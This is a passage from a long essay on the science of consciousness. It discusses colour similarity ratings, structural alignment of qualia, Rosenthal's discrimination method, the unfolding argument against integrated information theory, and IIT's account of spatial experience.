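Suppose Ben sees blue where Ann sees orange and orange where she sees blue, but both see red the same way. Ann's ratings are those of the first group in the example. Shown a red chip and an orange chip, Ben experiences red and blue, so he rates the difference 6, while Ann rates it 2. For the red and blue chips, he gives a 2 and she gives a 6. Comparing their tables chip by chip reveals the disagreement but not its cause. Unsupervised alignment reveals the cause, because the tables match perfectly when Ann's orange is paired with Ben's blue and her blue with his orange. An inversion of this kind would show up as a small mismatch between the aligned tables, with some colors paired under different labels.

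The colour-atypical participants did not show this pattern. Their matching rate with the neurotypical groups was low, but the mismatch left after the best alignment was also consistently larger than within either population. Their colours are related to one another differently, so their experience is not simply a relabelled version of the neurotypical one. Neurotypical groups mostly aligned with each other under the right labels, which counts against the idea that inversions like Ben's are common, if the ratings reflect experience.

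The test would miss any inversion that is an automorphism of colour experience, meaning one that preserves all the similarity relations between colours, because every rating would stay the same. Someone might also have a wholly different set of experiences that stand in the same relations as Ann's. Closely matching ratings are therefore necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not sufficient. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* attributes to such research the hypothesis that people have identical experiences if their experiences have the same structure. Kawakita and colleagues explicitly reject that inference. They point out that a language model can produce colour ratings that align with those of neurotypical people, and they don't conclude that the model sees colours.

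They do think the reverse inference holds, so that two people whose structures don't match must have different experiences. This is plausible for the structures themselves, but experimenters only have estimates of them. When Kawakita and colleagues formed smaller groups, of 16, 32 or 64 people, the alignments no longer reliably beat chance because there were too few ratings. A poor match between two populations is therefore evidence of different experiences only if each population aligns with itself on the same amount of data, as both did here with groups of 128 people. Ratings may also reflect things other than experience, such as what people know about colours and their names, and two people might differ only in that knowledge.

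Comparing more relations would make the test harder to pass by accident. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* requires whole qualia structures to align very well before they count as equivalent. Kawakita and colleagues suggest adding comparisons across the senses, such as how similar a musical note is to a colour. These would distinguish four colours from four sounds with the same six pairwise differences, because a note would usually be more like other sounds than like any colour. They would still not detect someone whose experiences all differed from Ann's but had all the same relations to one another.

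### Children, and the edge of the visual field

Rating how alike two things look takes very little language, so the method can be used with people who could not describe their experience. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a touch-panel version that the psychologist Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues developed for children as young as three. Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults rated pairs drawn from nine colours on a four-point scale from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". About half of the three-year-olds completed the task and answered reliably.

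The children's structures closely resembled the adults', across ages and in both countries. This surprised Moriguchi, because children's understanding and use of colour names change a great deal over the same years. If the ratings only reflected what participants had learned about colour words, they should change too. The team also reported that children's ratings of some pairs of colours moved slightly towards those of adults with age.

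Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia?*, showed that these shifts need not reflect any change in how the colours look. They simulated each child by picking a random adult from the study and adding noise to that adult's ratings, with more noise for younger children. Part of this noise was random answers, which the simulated three-year-olds gave on 20 per cent of pairs of different colours and the simulated twelve-year-olds on 5 per cent. The simulation reproduced the pattern that Moriguchi and colleagues found.

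The effect arises because ratings cannot go past the ends of the scale. Suppose that adults always give red and blue a 1, the lowest possible rating. A child who sees the colours in the same way but answers at random a fifth of the time will average 1.3, since random answers average 2.5. As the child grows more attentive, the average falls towards 1, as though red and blue had come to look less alike. This criticism removes the evidence for development but not the main finding. If adding noise to adults' ratings is enough to reproduce the children's, it is easier to believe that the underlying structures are alike.

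Bosten and Franklin's other objection applies to every study of this kind. They note that models of basic colour signals, early in the visual system, account well for structures obtained from colour ratings. The visual system represents colour at many levels, from the cones of the eye to the cortex, and a difference at any level could affect how similar two colours seem, so a similarity task cannot isolate the processes specific to colour experience. A proponent of qualia structure can answer that the ratings are meant to describe the experience, not to locate its cause. But the objection still makes it difficult to use the structure to choose between theories of consciousness, because a match with early colour signals may not indicate which later processes make the experience conscious.

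The same method can compare two regions of one person's vision. Colour mechanisms weaken towards the edge of the visual field, and some philosophers and scientists have concluded that the colours people seem to see there are partly an illusion. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Aizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Are Color Experiences the Same across the Visual Field?*, collected similarity judgments for colours in central and peripheral vision. They found equivalent relations in both, provided the patches were large. With a single observer, an experimenter can also show one patch at the centre and another at the edge and ask how alike they look, a direct comparison that can't be made between two people's experiences.

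This finding seems to conflict with what happens when people explore a scene freely. They often fail to notice when an experimenter removes the colour from most of their peripheral vision, as Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) recount in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*. The two results are compatible if peripheral colours look normal when people are asked to judge them, but people see less colour there at other times than they suppose. Similarity ratings only give information about the experiences people have while making comparisons.

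### Measuring a single structure

Alignment requires two structures, but Kusano, Saigo and Tsuchiya (2026) measured the diversity of one structure at a time. They applied two indices, magnitude and spread, to similarity judgments of colours and of emotion words. Hendren and colleagues explain that both indices estimate the effective number of distinguishable points.

Spread is the easier of the two to calculate. One first converts each difference *d* into a closeness *e*⁻ᵈ, which is 1 for identical colours and approaches 0 for very different ones. For each colour, one then adds up its closeness to every colour, including itself, and takes the reciprocal. The spread is the sum of these reciprocals. For four colours, it ranges from 1 if they are indistinguishable to almost 4 if they are extremely different. The red, orange, yellow and blue in the earlier invented table have a spread of about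 3.6.

Halving all the ratings in that table reduces the spread to about 2.8 but leaves every comparison between colours unchanged. The indices therefore depend on the size of the numbers, and Kleiner and Ludwig doubted that anyone experiences that part of a rating. The indices can still be useful for comparing people who use a scale in the same way.

Hendren and colleagues also mention that Togashi and colleagues are working to extend optimal transport to relations among more than two elements. This would let researchers compare IIT's Φ-structures directly with one another, because those structures contain such relations.

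### When the order changes the answer

Similarity judgments often depend on the direction of comparison, whereas a distance is the same in both directions. In the 1970s the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people considered North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. He explained such asymmetries by differences in how salient the two things are or in how much people know about them. That explanation works less well for patches of colour, because there is little to know about them.

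Colour similarity ratings can depend on the order of the two colours. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* (2002), participants rated pairs of colour patches before and after an unrelated training task that showed some of the colours ten times as often as others. This difference in exposure produced predictable asymmetries in the ratings. In *A quantum geometric framework for modeling color similarity judgments* (2023), Epping, Fisher and colleagues showed colour patches one after the other and also found that some ratings changed when they reversed the order.

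Ratings that depend on the order of the colours are a problem for any model that represents colours as points and dissimilarity as the distance between them. If a participant rates red followed by orange as 2 and orange followed by red as 3, no arrangement of points can reproduce both answers. Kawakita and colleagues largely avoided the issue by showing both circles at once. Their geometric model would have removed any asymmetry anyway, since it assigns one distance to each pair. The alignment formula works equally well on a table with different values for the two orders, so only the step from ratings to points would have to change.

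Epping and colleagues replaced distances with a geometry borrowed from quantum theory, though they use only the mathematics and don't suggest that the brain is a quantum computer. In a simple version, an arrow of length 1 stands for the participant's state of mind, and each colour is a line through the arrow's starting point. Seeing a colour projects the arrow onto that colour's line, like a shadow, and seeing a second colour projects the result onto the second line. The squared length of the final arrow measures how similar the two colours are.

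If the arrow is about 27° from the line for red and 45° from the line for orange, on the same side, the two lines are about 18° apart. Each projection multiplies the squared length by the squared cosine of the angle. Projecting onto red and then orange gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while the opposite order gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The angle between the lines is the same in both cases, so the asymmetry comes from where the participant's state starts.

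A proponent of qualia structure can explain these effects in two ways. The order may change the experience itself, because the first patch affects how the second one looks or how the two compare. Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues (2025) take a view of this sort, treating order effects as one sign that qualia have a quantum-like mathematical structure. Alternatively, the colours may look the same in either order, while the way participants turn a comparison into a number changes. The training experiment makes this second explanation hard to dismiss, because showing people some colours more often was enough to change their ratings. Ratings alone cannot settle which explanation is right. Averaging the two orders gives a symmetric distance but discards any information in the asymmetry.

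### Rosenthal's objection to ratings

Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, argues that researchers should not build quality spaces from ratings. He holds that a rating is an introspective judgment about one's own mental qualities, and that nobody can check its accuracy, because that would require knowing independently which qualities occurred. The experimenter controls the colour on the screen but not the quality it produces in the subject, and the same colour might produce a slightly different quality on a later trial.

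He adds evidence that people are worse at introspecting on their experiences than at judging objects. In experiments from the 1980s and 1990s, participants were slower and less accurate when told to match how colours appeared to them than when told to match the properties of the coloured object. He also doubts that relative similarity always has a clear meaning. Orange is plainly more like red than like green, but it is not obvious whether red is more like turquoise or forest green.

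The experiments are only limited evidence against the colour ratings of Kawakita and colleagues. They tested colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different lighting, where how a colour appears can differ from the object's own property. Comparing two circles on the same grey background is a much simpler task. Hendren and colleagues argue that such comparisons require only minimal introspection and little memory or reasoning. One could even reply that the participants were judging the circles and not their own minds. This would avoid Rosenthal's objection but weaken the claim that the ratings describe experience.

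His point about unclear comparisons is harder to answer. Kawakita and colleagues required consistent answers, but someone can give the same arbitrary answer twice. Most comparisons in a matrix of 93 colours are between colours that are far apart, where it is least clear what a rating of 5 instead of 6 means.

### Building a space from what people can tell apart

Since 1991, Rosenthal has defended an alternative, the discrimination method, which measures distance in steps of the smallest difference a person can notice. People are inconsistent near this limit, so the experimenter sets a criterion, such as noticing the difference on half the trials.

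The resulting map initially describes stimuli. To turn it into a map of mental qualities, Rosenthal argues that someone can tell two stimuli apart only if the stimuli produce different mental qualities. If red were 30 steps from orange and 90 from blue, red would be more similar to orange than to blue, and no one would need to rate their similarity.

One advantage of discrimination tests is that the experimenter knows exactly which stimuli were present and can repeat the trial. The tests also work with animals, which can learn to respond differently to two stimuli even though they cannot rate them. Discrimination tests may be more sensitive than ratings, too. Rosenthal cites work by the philosopher Diana Raffman in which participants judged slightly different colours to be identical, yet registered the difference when they had to match them. Kawakita and colleagues agree that discrimination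 tests might capture finer relations than ratings do.

Mapping a whole space this way would take enormously long, and Rosenthal doesn't propose that anyone do it. He offers the method as an account of what a quality space is. In practice he would accept multidimensional scaling as a shortcut, if experimenters worked out which of two colours is closer to a third by counting noticeable steps. His theory therefore doesn't yet have an equivalent of the 93-colour matrix.

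Rosenthal also uses his account to argue against undetectable inversion. Like Kleiner, he thinks that an experimenter could detect an inversion in a space without symmetries. He argues that if a space has an axis of symmetry, its two halves would represent the same qualities. This second step is hard to reconcile with his own principle that stimuli someone can tell apart must produce different qualities, because a person could still tell a colour on one side of the axis from its mirror image on the other.

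### What discrimination still takes from behaviour

The philosopher Holger Lyre objects that discriminations only compare two things at a time and cannot put experiences in order, so researchers still need similarity judgments. Rosenthal replies that what it is like to see red just is how things seem when one perceives a red object. He concludes that the noticeable differences that put the objects' colours in order also put the experiences in order. This works only if appearances are arranged in the same way as the stimuli, and a defender of ratings would want to check that by asking people how the colours look.

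Rosenthal himself emphasises that discrimination is also possible without consciousness, since people can guess correctly about stimuli they deny seeing. He concludes that mental qualities can occur unconsciously. If so, a map of everything someone can discriminate doesn't show which of its qualities that person experiences. To determine that, he relies on sincere verbal reports, which he calls the "gold standard" for what an experience is like. He regards them as almost always accurate about how things seem, though he thinks introspection is unreliable about the underlying qualities.

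Rosenthal's method relies less on introspection but just as much on behaviour. Experimenters identify every noticeable difference from a response, such as a button press, a forced guess or an animal's trained reaction, so a system that gave the same responses to the same stimuli would have the same quality space. Kleiner and Hoel use the term "report" broadly enough to cover these responses once an experimenter infers an experience from them.

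Rosenthal suggests testing animals for change blindness, in which an observer fails to notice a change in a display. If an animal misses the change on one measure but its behaviour on another shows that it registered the change, he would infer that it perceived the change unconsciously, and therefore that animals of its kind also perceive things consciously. This inference requires treating one of the two behaviours as a sign of what the animal is aware of, but the discrimination data give no basis for choosing between them.

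## Whether a replacement system can keep every similarity judgment

A similarity table holds far more information than a "seen" response, so a replacement system might be able to copy the response but not the table. The invented table for red, orange, yellow and blue is small enough to show what copying a table involves.

### Four colours and three machines

The volunteer's six ratings range from 2, for red and orange, to 7, for orange and blue. The first machine is a recurrent network of 100 units that gives the same six ratings. It receives two colours from a camera, and its units then exchange signals for 20 rounds. In each round, every unit updates its activity based on the two colours and the other units' activity in the previous round. After the last round, the machine displays a rating.

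An engineer builds the second machine by unfolding the first into a row of 20 groups of 100 units. The first group does the calculations that the original network did in round one and passes the results to the second group, which does the round-two calculations, and so on. Every group also receives the two colours, but no signal travels back to an earlier group. If both machines start from rest, they do the same arithmetic in the same order, so their ratings are identical. The third machine, also without loops, recognises the two colours and looks up their rating in a list of six ratings.

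If we treat the whole table as the inference data, an experimenter infers the same qualia structure, *D*, from all three machines. IIT does not treat them alike, because only the first has feedback loops. Suppose, generously, that IIT's calculations for the first machine yield four Φ-structures whose differences match *D*. The theory is then right about that machine. For the second it predicts no experience, and therefore no colours that could be alike or different. With *o* as the dataset from the first machine and *o*′ as the dataset from the second,

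*inf*(*o*) = *inf*(*o*′) = *D*, *pred*(*o*) = {*D*}, *pred*(*o*′) = {no experience}.

The two predictions have nothing in common, so replacing one machine with the other is a substitution. Either IIT is wrong about the second machine, or that machine's ratings are a bad guide to what it experiences.

An engineer could build all three machines for any of the 8⁶ = 262,144 ways to fill in the table with ratings from 0 to 7. The substitution is therefore universal, which is the case that Kleiner and Hoel's first theorem covers.

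Proponents of IIT accept that such pairs of systems exist. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) constructed one in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. Their recurrent system has integrated information in every state and their feedforward system has none, yet the two behave identically over at least four time steps, which allow 6,561 different inputs. They conclude that an unconscious system can do what a conscious one does, so they keep IIT's prediction that the two systems differ in consciousness and reject the inference from behavior to consciousness.

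### Why a bigger table does not help

The 93 colours in the study by Kawakita and colleagues form 4,278 pairs, or 8,556 if the order of the two colours matters. Four colours form only six pairs, but those six differences can be ranked in 720 ways, so a theory about people that guessed the ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of being right. A guess at the ranking of 4,278 differences would almost certainly be wrong. A large table of similarity judgments can therefore rule out a great many theories about a given system.

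But a substitute can store the answers instead of guessing. A rating on an eight-step scale takes three bits of memory, so a list for all 4,278 pairs fits into about 1.6 kilobytes, as much as 270 words of plain text. If the order of the items in a pair matters, the list takes twice that. People are also inconsistent, but a machine can imitate this by storing how often they give each rating to each pair and drawing ratings at random in those proportions.

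A larger table of similarity judgments narrows the range of systems that could have produced the data. A box that always presses "seen" can pass for a person on one trial, but it can't produce the table. However, the table constrains only the system's output, and an engineer can list any output that an experimenter can write down. Partial substitutes already exist. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) found in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* that some language models' colour ratings have a structure that corresponds to the human one.

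Kleiner and Hoel had already considered theories based on an isomorphism between experience and a physical system. They accept that one might judge such a theory by how well it fits the structure of experience, but they deny that a good fit could replace testing. A good fit could do that only if the theory followed uniquely from the nature of experience, and no theory does, partly because nobody knows what nonhuman experience is like.

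### Discrimination tests and eye movements

Discrimination tests are as easy to copy as ratings, because a machine can store how often people notice the difference between each pair of stimuli. Involuntary responses look more promising, because the volunteer doesn't choose them. In a no-report version of binocular rivalry, each eye is shown stripes drifting in a different direction, and the experimenter tracks the volunteer's eyes, which follow whichever stripes she currently sees. Similarly, if people's pupils reacted more strongly to a change of colour the more different they rated the two colours, an experimenter could then try to build a similarity table from pupil measurements alone.

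In research on humans, such methods help to separate the brain activity that goes with an experience from the activity involved in reporting it. But involuntary signs are also inference data, so a substitute just has to reproduce them too. The unfolded network could control a mechanical pupil as easily as a display.

Usher and colleagues reply that experimenters sometimes need no public measurement. If an awake person attends to a clear, unmasked stimulus, we can infer that she sees it, because we would see it in her place. By the same reasoning, we could infer that orange looks more like red than like blue to her. This reasoning assumes that her brain works like ours, and Usher and colleagues say so explicitly. They accept a report as good evidence only if the system resembles us in brain structure and information processing, so the ratings from the second and third machines would be weak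 evidence.

This blocks the substitution, but the experimenter now relies on a system's internal structure to infer what it experiences. If the required resemblance includes recurrent wiring, the rule excludes the feedforward machine's ratings before they can count against a theory that requires recurrence. Usher and colleagues answer that researchers can first test the requirement on people, by disrupting recurrent processing with magnetic stimulation and checking whether the experience changes. Such a test isn't circular, because its results could count against the theory. But it compares people only with other people, so researchers would still have to extrapolate from its results to the machine.

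### Keeping up over time

The three machines give the same answer whenever they receive the same pair, but people don't always. In the 2002 training experiment, seeing some colours more often than others changed how participants later rated them. Usher (2021), in *Refuting the unfolding-argument on the irrelevance of causal structure to consciousness*, argues that feedforward and recurrent networks may be equivalent only for static functions from input to output, and not for patterns over time or for how a network reacts when someone alters its structure.

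The output of a recurrent network depends on its current state as well as its input. It can stay active without input, and it can show hysteresis, meaning that its response to a stimulus depends on its earlier states. Usher and colleagues suggest that dreams rely on this self-sustaining activity, which would mean that a feedforward network could not produce them.

Rating sessions, however, are finite. Neurotypical participants in the 93-colour study gave 324 ratings each. A list that covered every possible history would still be too long to build, since 4,278 possible pairs on each of 324 trials allow more than 10¹¹⁷⁶ sequences. Unfolding produces a much smaller system, because the second machine needs only one group of units for each round and so grows in proportion to the length of the session. Oizumi and colleagues likewise gave their feedforward system a memory by passing each unit's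 state along a chain, with one unit for every past time step.

Safron (2022) warns in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* that unfolding a system the size of the human brain might take "supra-astronomical resources" even for a few hundred milliseconds. That is plausible if unfolding requires a complete list of histories. But if brain activity could be divided into one-millisecond steps, unfolding 300 milliseconds step by step would take about 300 times as many units as the brain has, which would be absurd to build but would not require astronomical resources.

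The division into steps is disputed. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, see this division as the core of the controversy, because unfolding adds layers within discrete moments and leaves open what happens if time in the brain is continuous. A theory that ties experience to continuous time could say that the second machine lacks something essential. The ratings would not show this, because the volunteer gives only one per trial.

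Altering the machines reveals a difference. If an experimenter weakens one connection in the recurrent network, the damage affects all 20 rounds. The unfolded network has 20 copies of that connection, and weakening one copy affects only one round, so the two machines may then give different ratings. The experimenter would have to weaken all 20 copies to restore the match. Whether the machines react alike therefore depends on what counts as the same alteration, and deciding that requires looking inside them. An engineer who knew the planned alterations in advance could also build a machine that gave the right ratings after each one.

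Herzog and colleagues avoid the dispute by replacing the unfolded network with a computer simulation of the brain. A simulation keeps track of the brain's state, so it can show hysteresis and stay active without input. It can also change its simulated connections as the person learns. Albantakis and colleagues hold that a digital computer could emulate everything a conscious person does while experiencing nothing, or at least nothing like what we experience. So for IIT, the simulation is a substitution even if unfolding fails. Defenders of recurrent processing theory, by contrast, could say that simulated feedback is enough for experience. Usher and colleagues mention such a reading but doubt that anyone can define it clearly.

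Learning poses a related problem for static substitutes. O'Reilly-Shah, Selvitella and Schurger (2025), in *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument*, prove that no static feedforward network is equivalent to a recurrent network whose connections change rapidly. Closer To Truth's *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism* explains that the result concerns unbounded time, and that a system matching the recurrent network indefinitely would have to be equally plastic and so would not be a genuinely different system. Over 324 trials, a fixed network with a long enough memory can match it. The result helps theories that tie consciousness to plasticity more than it helps IIT, under which even a simulation that learns lacks human-like experience.

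Hoel would not accept the fixed network with a memory as a fair replacement. He argues that if a device needs a record of earlier trials along with each new pair of colours, the record is part of its input, so the device no longer has the same input–output function as the person. But the experimenter presents only colours to both, and the record can stay inside the device. The similarity ratings can't settle whether the record counts as input or as part of the device.

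### Theories that give the substitute the same structure

A change inside a system is a substitution only if it also changes the theory's prediction. Ganesh objects that Kleiner and Hoel build this change in prediction into their definition of independence, which lets any two sets of internal data accompany the same report. A theory may make incompatible predictions for some pairs of systems, as minimal information requires, but never for two systems that give the same reports.

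Ganesh's example is a tollbooth controller, designed by Hanson and Walker, that cycles through eight states and can be built with or without feedback. The state stored as 100 in the version with feedback has the same role as the state stored as 111 in the version without, because both respond to each input with the same output and then move on to corresponding states. IIT makes different predictions for the two versions, whereas a theory defined only over the roles of states makes the same prediction for both. Ganesh generalises this to any two systems with the same input–output behaviour. Each state of one has a counterpart in the other with the same role, so a theory defined over roles makes the same predictions for both systems, and no substitution exists.

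Hoel replies that such a theory is strictly dependent and therefore trivial. Ganesh had tried to answer this objection in advance by pointing out that many states produce the same output, so a report doesn't reveal which state a system is in. Similarly, a thermometer reading doesn't reveal the energy of each molecule.

Both are right, but about different amounts of data. A single rating of 2 doesn't determine the state, but a complete record of how a machine responds to every sequence of inputs does, because all finite-state machines with the same complete record reduce to the same smallest machine. A larger similarity table covers more of that record. For a theory defined over roles, richer data therefore leave less room for error in the prediction and bring it closer to strict dependence.

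Other theories lie between this one and IIT. One might hold that the difference between two colour experiences is the distance between the patterns of activity that the colours produce. After the recurrent network's last round, its 100 units have exactly the same activity as the last group in the unfolded network. The theory therefore implies the same structure for both, and unfolding does not threaten it. But suppose the third machine recognises colours with four units, one for each colour. Red produces the pattern (1, 0, 0, 0), orange (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. Any two of these patterns are √2 apart, so the theory predicts that all four colours are equally different, but the machine's ratings range from 2 to 7.

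| Machine | Structure inferred from ratings | IIT (as supposed) | Activity-pattern theory | Theory defined over roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | *D* | *D* | *D* | *D* |
| Unfolded network | *D* | no experience | *D* | *D* |
| List | *D* | no experience | all colours equally different | *D* |

Many functionalists would agree with the activity-pattern theory here, because they care how a system arrives at its answers. One program might place colours in a space and calculate the distance between them, while another looks up the distance in a list. Under a theory that requires the calculation, the two programs are not equivalent, even though they give the same ratings. Usher and colleagues illustrate the general point with sorting programs, which can sort the same list by different methods.

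### When the structure produces the judgments

Both theorems might still not apply to structural data if the structure that a theory measures also produced the judgments. Changing the structure would then physically cause the ratings to change, and the theory could be wrong about how they changed.

*Beyond accommodation* discusses the hypothesis that lateral connections between neurons in a sensory area implement the quality space for that sense. IIT has long made the related prediction that locally strengthening or weakening connections within a map-like visual area would distort the space a person sees, even if the signals from the eye stayed the same. Experiments by Song, Haun and Tononi suggest that such a local change is enough to alter how spatial relations look.

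In a comparable experiment on colour, an experimenter might weaken the connections between neurons that respond to red and those that respond to orange. If the volunteer's rating for red and orange rose from 2 to 4 and her other five ratings stayed the same, that would be evidence that the connections help produce the ratings. The experimenter would have to rule out that the intervention had merely changed how she used the scale. The experimenter would also have to use the theory to predict, before the intervention, which rating should change and in which direction.

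So far this concerns people, but avoiding the first theorem also requires that no system in *P* can produce the ratings while bypassing the structure. The list bypasses it completely. A defender of the theory could restrict *P* to brains, or add tests that a list can't pass, such as rating colours that aren't on it. An unfolded network or a simulation would still pass that test.

Even in a human brain, a person's reports may stay the same when the experience a theory predicts changes. IIT predicts that disabling neurons that are already silent changes a person's experience, although the pattern of firing stays the same. That firing also drives the hand that gives the rating, so on that trial the prediction would change and the report would not. This would be a substitution inside a human brain, of the kind that Kleiner and Hoel conjectured. A whole table of ratings is more likely to show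 an effect than a single rating, because neurons that are silent for red and orange may fire for blue, and disabling them could change the ratings that involve blue. But the rating for red and orange would stay at 2, even if IIT predicted that the difference between those experiences had changed.

A close link between structure and ratings falls short of strict dependence, which holds by definition. Even if connections and ratings agreed in everyone researchers ever tested, the theory would still be falsifiable, because a brain with weak connections and a low rating is conceivable, and finding one would count against the theory.

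The theory becomes unfalsifiable if researchers use the ratings to decide what the structure is. They have to choose a brain area, a group of neurons and a way of converting connection strengths into distances. If they keep adjusting these choices until the result matches the ratings, they may be able to match any ratings at all. For example, six adjustable weights, one for each pair of colours, will reproduce any six ratings, and the prediction data are then a function of the inference data.

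A large table helps prevent this. Researchers could make all their choices using 50 of the 93 colours, which form 1,225 pairs, and then predict the remaining 3,053 ratings without adjusting those choices to improve the fit. This precaution does not deal with the list, though. A theorist might say that the list has the required structure too, since its entries stand in the right relations. Anything that gave the right ratings would then have the structure by definition, and the theory would be strictly dependent after all.

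Hoel also requires that whatever protects a theory from substitution be present at every moment for which the theory predicts an experience. Otherwise one could swap in an unconscious system during the gaps. People rarely rate colours, and a volunteer who looks at a red wall between trials isn't comparing it with anything. One could imagine replacing her colour-processing tissue with a static device and restoring the tissue before the next rating. An experimenter can guard against this by asking for ratings without warning, so that the device would have to be ready to give any rating in the table at any time. The gaps then raise the same question as the trials, which is whether anything can be ready in this way without the structure that the theory measures.

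## Introspective description of a single experience

When a volunteer looks at a blank wall between trials, it looks spread out in space to her, even though she isn't pressing a button or comparing it with anything. Proponents of IIT count this as evidence that she has first-hand, before anyone asks her about it. If they are right, a replacement system that gives all the same reports might still not reproduce all of the evidence.

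### Parts of one experience

Hendren and colleagues call IIT's method "intrinsic" and the study of similarity judgments "extrinsic". The extrinsic method produces a structure of relations between whole experiences, such as how far red is from orange. The intrinsic method produces a structure of relations between parts of a single experience, such as the overlap between two patches of the wall.

IIT's proponents test each of the theory's essential properties by trying to conceive of an experience that lacks it. They conclude that unity is essential, for example, because anyone who tries to imagine an experience that isn't unified ends up imagining two unified experiences. To study a particular kind of experience, they set aside whatever else comes with it and ask what its basic parts are and how those parts combine. They then compute the Φ-structure of a network that might underlie the experience,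 and look in that structure for a counterpart to each feature they found.

In *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, Haun and Tononi (2019) made the first attempt to explain the character of an experience in this way. They chose space because it is present in most experiences and is easier to take apart by introspection than colour or pain.

### Why space feels extended

In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) treat the spot as the basic part of spatial experience. A spot is any region of the visual field that one can pick out, from a single point to the whole field. They claim that four relations among spots make space feel extended, and that these relations hold in every conceivable experience of space.

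To find the same relations in a physical system, Haun and Tononi simulated a grid of eight units in a row, labelled A to H. Each unit affects itself and its neighbours, and all eight are off. The units form 255 different groups, and the calculation treats each group in the same way. For the group C and D, it finds the units whose next state depends most on C and D acting together, beyond what the two would do separately. These are C and D themselves, with a value of 0.081. The same search backwards in time also identifies C and D as the cause, with a value of 0.052. The smaller number becomes the value for the group, on the principle that the weaker of the two limits the whole.

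IIT calls the cause and effect of a group of units, taken together, a distinction. A group that one can split without losing anything specifies no distinction. In the grid, 133 of the 255 groups specify one. Two distinctions are related if their causes or effects overlap on the same units in the same state.

| Relation | Among spots | In the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Every spot overlaps itself | The cause of CDE overlaps its effect |
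| Connection | Any spot partly overlaps another, and the area they share is a spot | CDE and DEF share DE |
| Fusion | Any spot partly overlaps another, and the two together make a spot | CDE and DEF together make CDEF |
| Inclusion | Any spot contains another or lies inside one | CDE contains DE and lies inside CDEF |

Other spatial properties follow from these. A spot's location is the set of larger spots that contain it, much as a postal address lists the street, town and country around a house. The distance between two spots corresponds to the smallest spot that joins them.

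Of the 133 distinctions, 117 satisfied connection, fusion and inclusion. Most of the exceptions had a cause and effect on a single unit, which makes them the counterparts of points. Haun and Tononi then scrambled the connections, making some of them negative. The scrambled network had more distinctions, 153, but none satisfied all three relations. When they kept the grid's original connections and switched on four neighbouring units, like a bright star in a dark sky, most of the structure stayed spatial.

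These results follow closely from the wiring. The number 133 is how many groups one can pick from a row of eight units without skipping more than one unit at a time. Nearby units share inputs and outputs, so they specify causes and effects together, while distant units do not. The calculation therefore recovers the layout of a row from its connections alone. To say that feeling extended consists in having this layout is a further claim.

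Haun and Tononi also did not carry out every step of the theory. They were interested in the quality of experience, not its quantity, so they did not compute Φ for the grid. They examined a two-dimensional grid, which would be closer to the visual cortex, only through a few examples. Even the eight-unit row has a full structure with 7,976 relations between pairs of distinctions and more than 870,000 among triples.

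### How much introspection can check

Haun and Tononi don't claim that anyone can introspect thousands of relations. They argue that when someone attends to a patch of the wall, the brain increases the responsiveness of a group of units, which highlights many distinctions at once. Introspection can therefore confirm the match only coarsely. They infer that the match extends to individual distinctions because they think that is the best explanation. They also concede that nobody can see space without seeing some colour, or pick out a spot without applying the concept of a spot.

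They did not test the four relations themselves on volunteers, but invited readers to check them by looking. Most people would probably agree that two overlapping patches of wall share a patch. They would also agree that overlapping areas on a map share an area and that overlapping runs of letters in the alphabet share letters, so their agreement may reflect the logic of regions rather than the feeling of space.

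The account does make predictions about people. One is that altering connections within a visual area changes how space looks. Song, Haun and Tononi tested this by repeatedly showing volunteers points that flashed in synchrony at two positions, intending to alter the connections between the corresponding neurons. Afterwards, points at untrained positions further apart looked closer together than before. The result fits the prediction, but the volunteers had to judge the distances, so the evidence again consists of reports.

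A larger test concerns the blind spot, the region of each eye's visual field where the retina has no receptors. The part of the visual cortex that corresponds to it receives no direct signals from that eye, and there is less cortex there than for neighbouring regions. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* (Abbatecola, ’t Hart and colleagues, 2026) takes IIT to predict that the blind spot may also seem to contain less space. Two rival theories hold that the brain's internal models compensate, so distortions should be small or absent. Proponents of all three theories, including Tononi, helped design the study.

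Participants wear red and green glasses so the experimenters can show stimuli to one eye at a time. In three experiments, with 32 participants planned for each, they judge the distance between two dots, the size of a circle and the curvature of a moving dot's path. The experimenters compare judgments of stimuli that span or adjoin the blind spot with judgments of stimuli elsewhere. They also compare that eye with the other, which has no blind spot at the same place. Earlier studies found little or no distortion across the blind spot. When Abbatecola and colleagues published the protocol in January 2026, they were still collecting data and had no results.

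If participants judge distances across the blind spot correctly, a defender of IIT could say that space looked compressed to them and that they corrected for it in their judgments. Agreeing on the prediction in advance makes that reply harder to make, but the reply is still consistent with the theory.

### Redness has no visible parts

Colour is harder because, as Hendren and colleagues put it, redness "just feels monolithically red". They still maintain that all quality is structure, so redness must have parts that introspection doesn't reveal. They hypothesise that small, densely interconnected groups of colour-selective neurons specify a substructure for each colour, which they call a colour kernel. They describe the kernel as a placeholder, since nobody yet knows what its structure would be.

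Hendren and colleagues propose to discover the parts of redness by running the method in reverse, starting from people's similarity ratings. The structures computed for two hues might line up in several ways, for instance by brightness instead of by hue. The researchers would look for the pattern whose alignment reproduces the ratings, and infer the parts of redness from it. They expect the approach to be even more useful for taste and smell, where the similarities are less familiar. For example, few people could predict whether most drinkers would find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white.

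Under this plan, researchers can no longer claim to know the structure first-hand. Their evidence about redness would be the same ratings that a list or an unfolded network can produce, plus a theory about what underlies them. Hendren and colleagues also want to use the ratings to guide the search for the pattern and to validate the result, which would be circular unless researchers held some colours back for the test.

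### Two networks that look at the same dot

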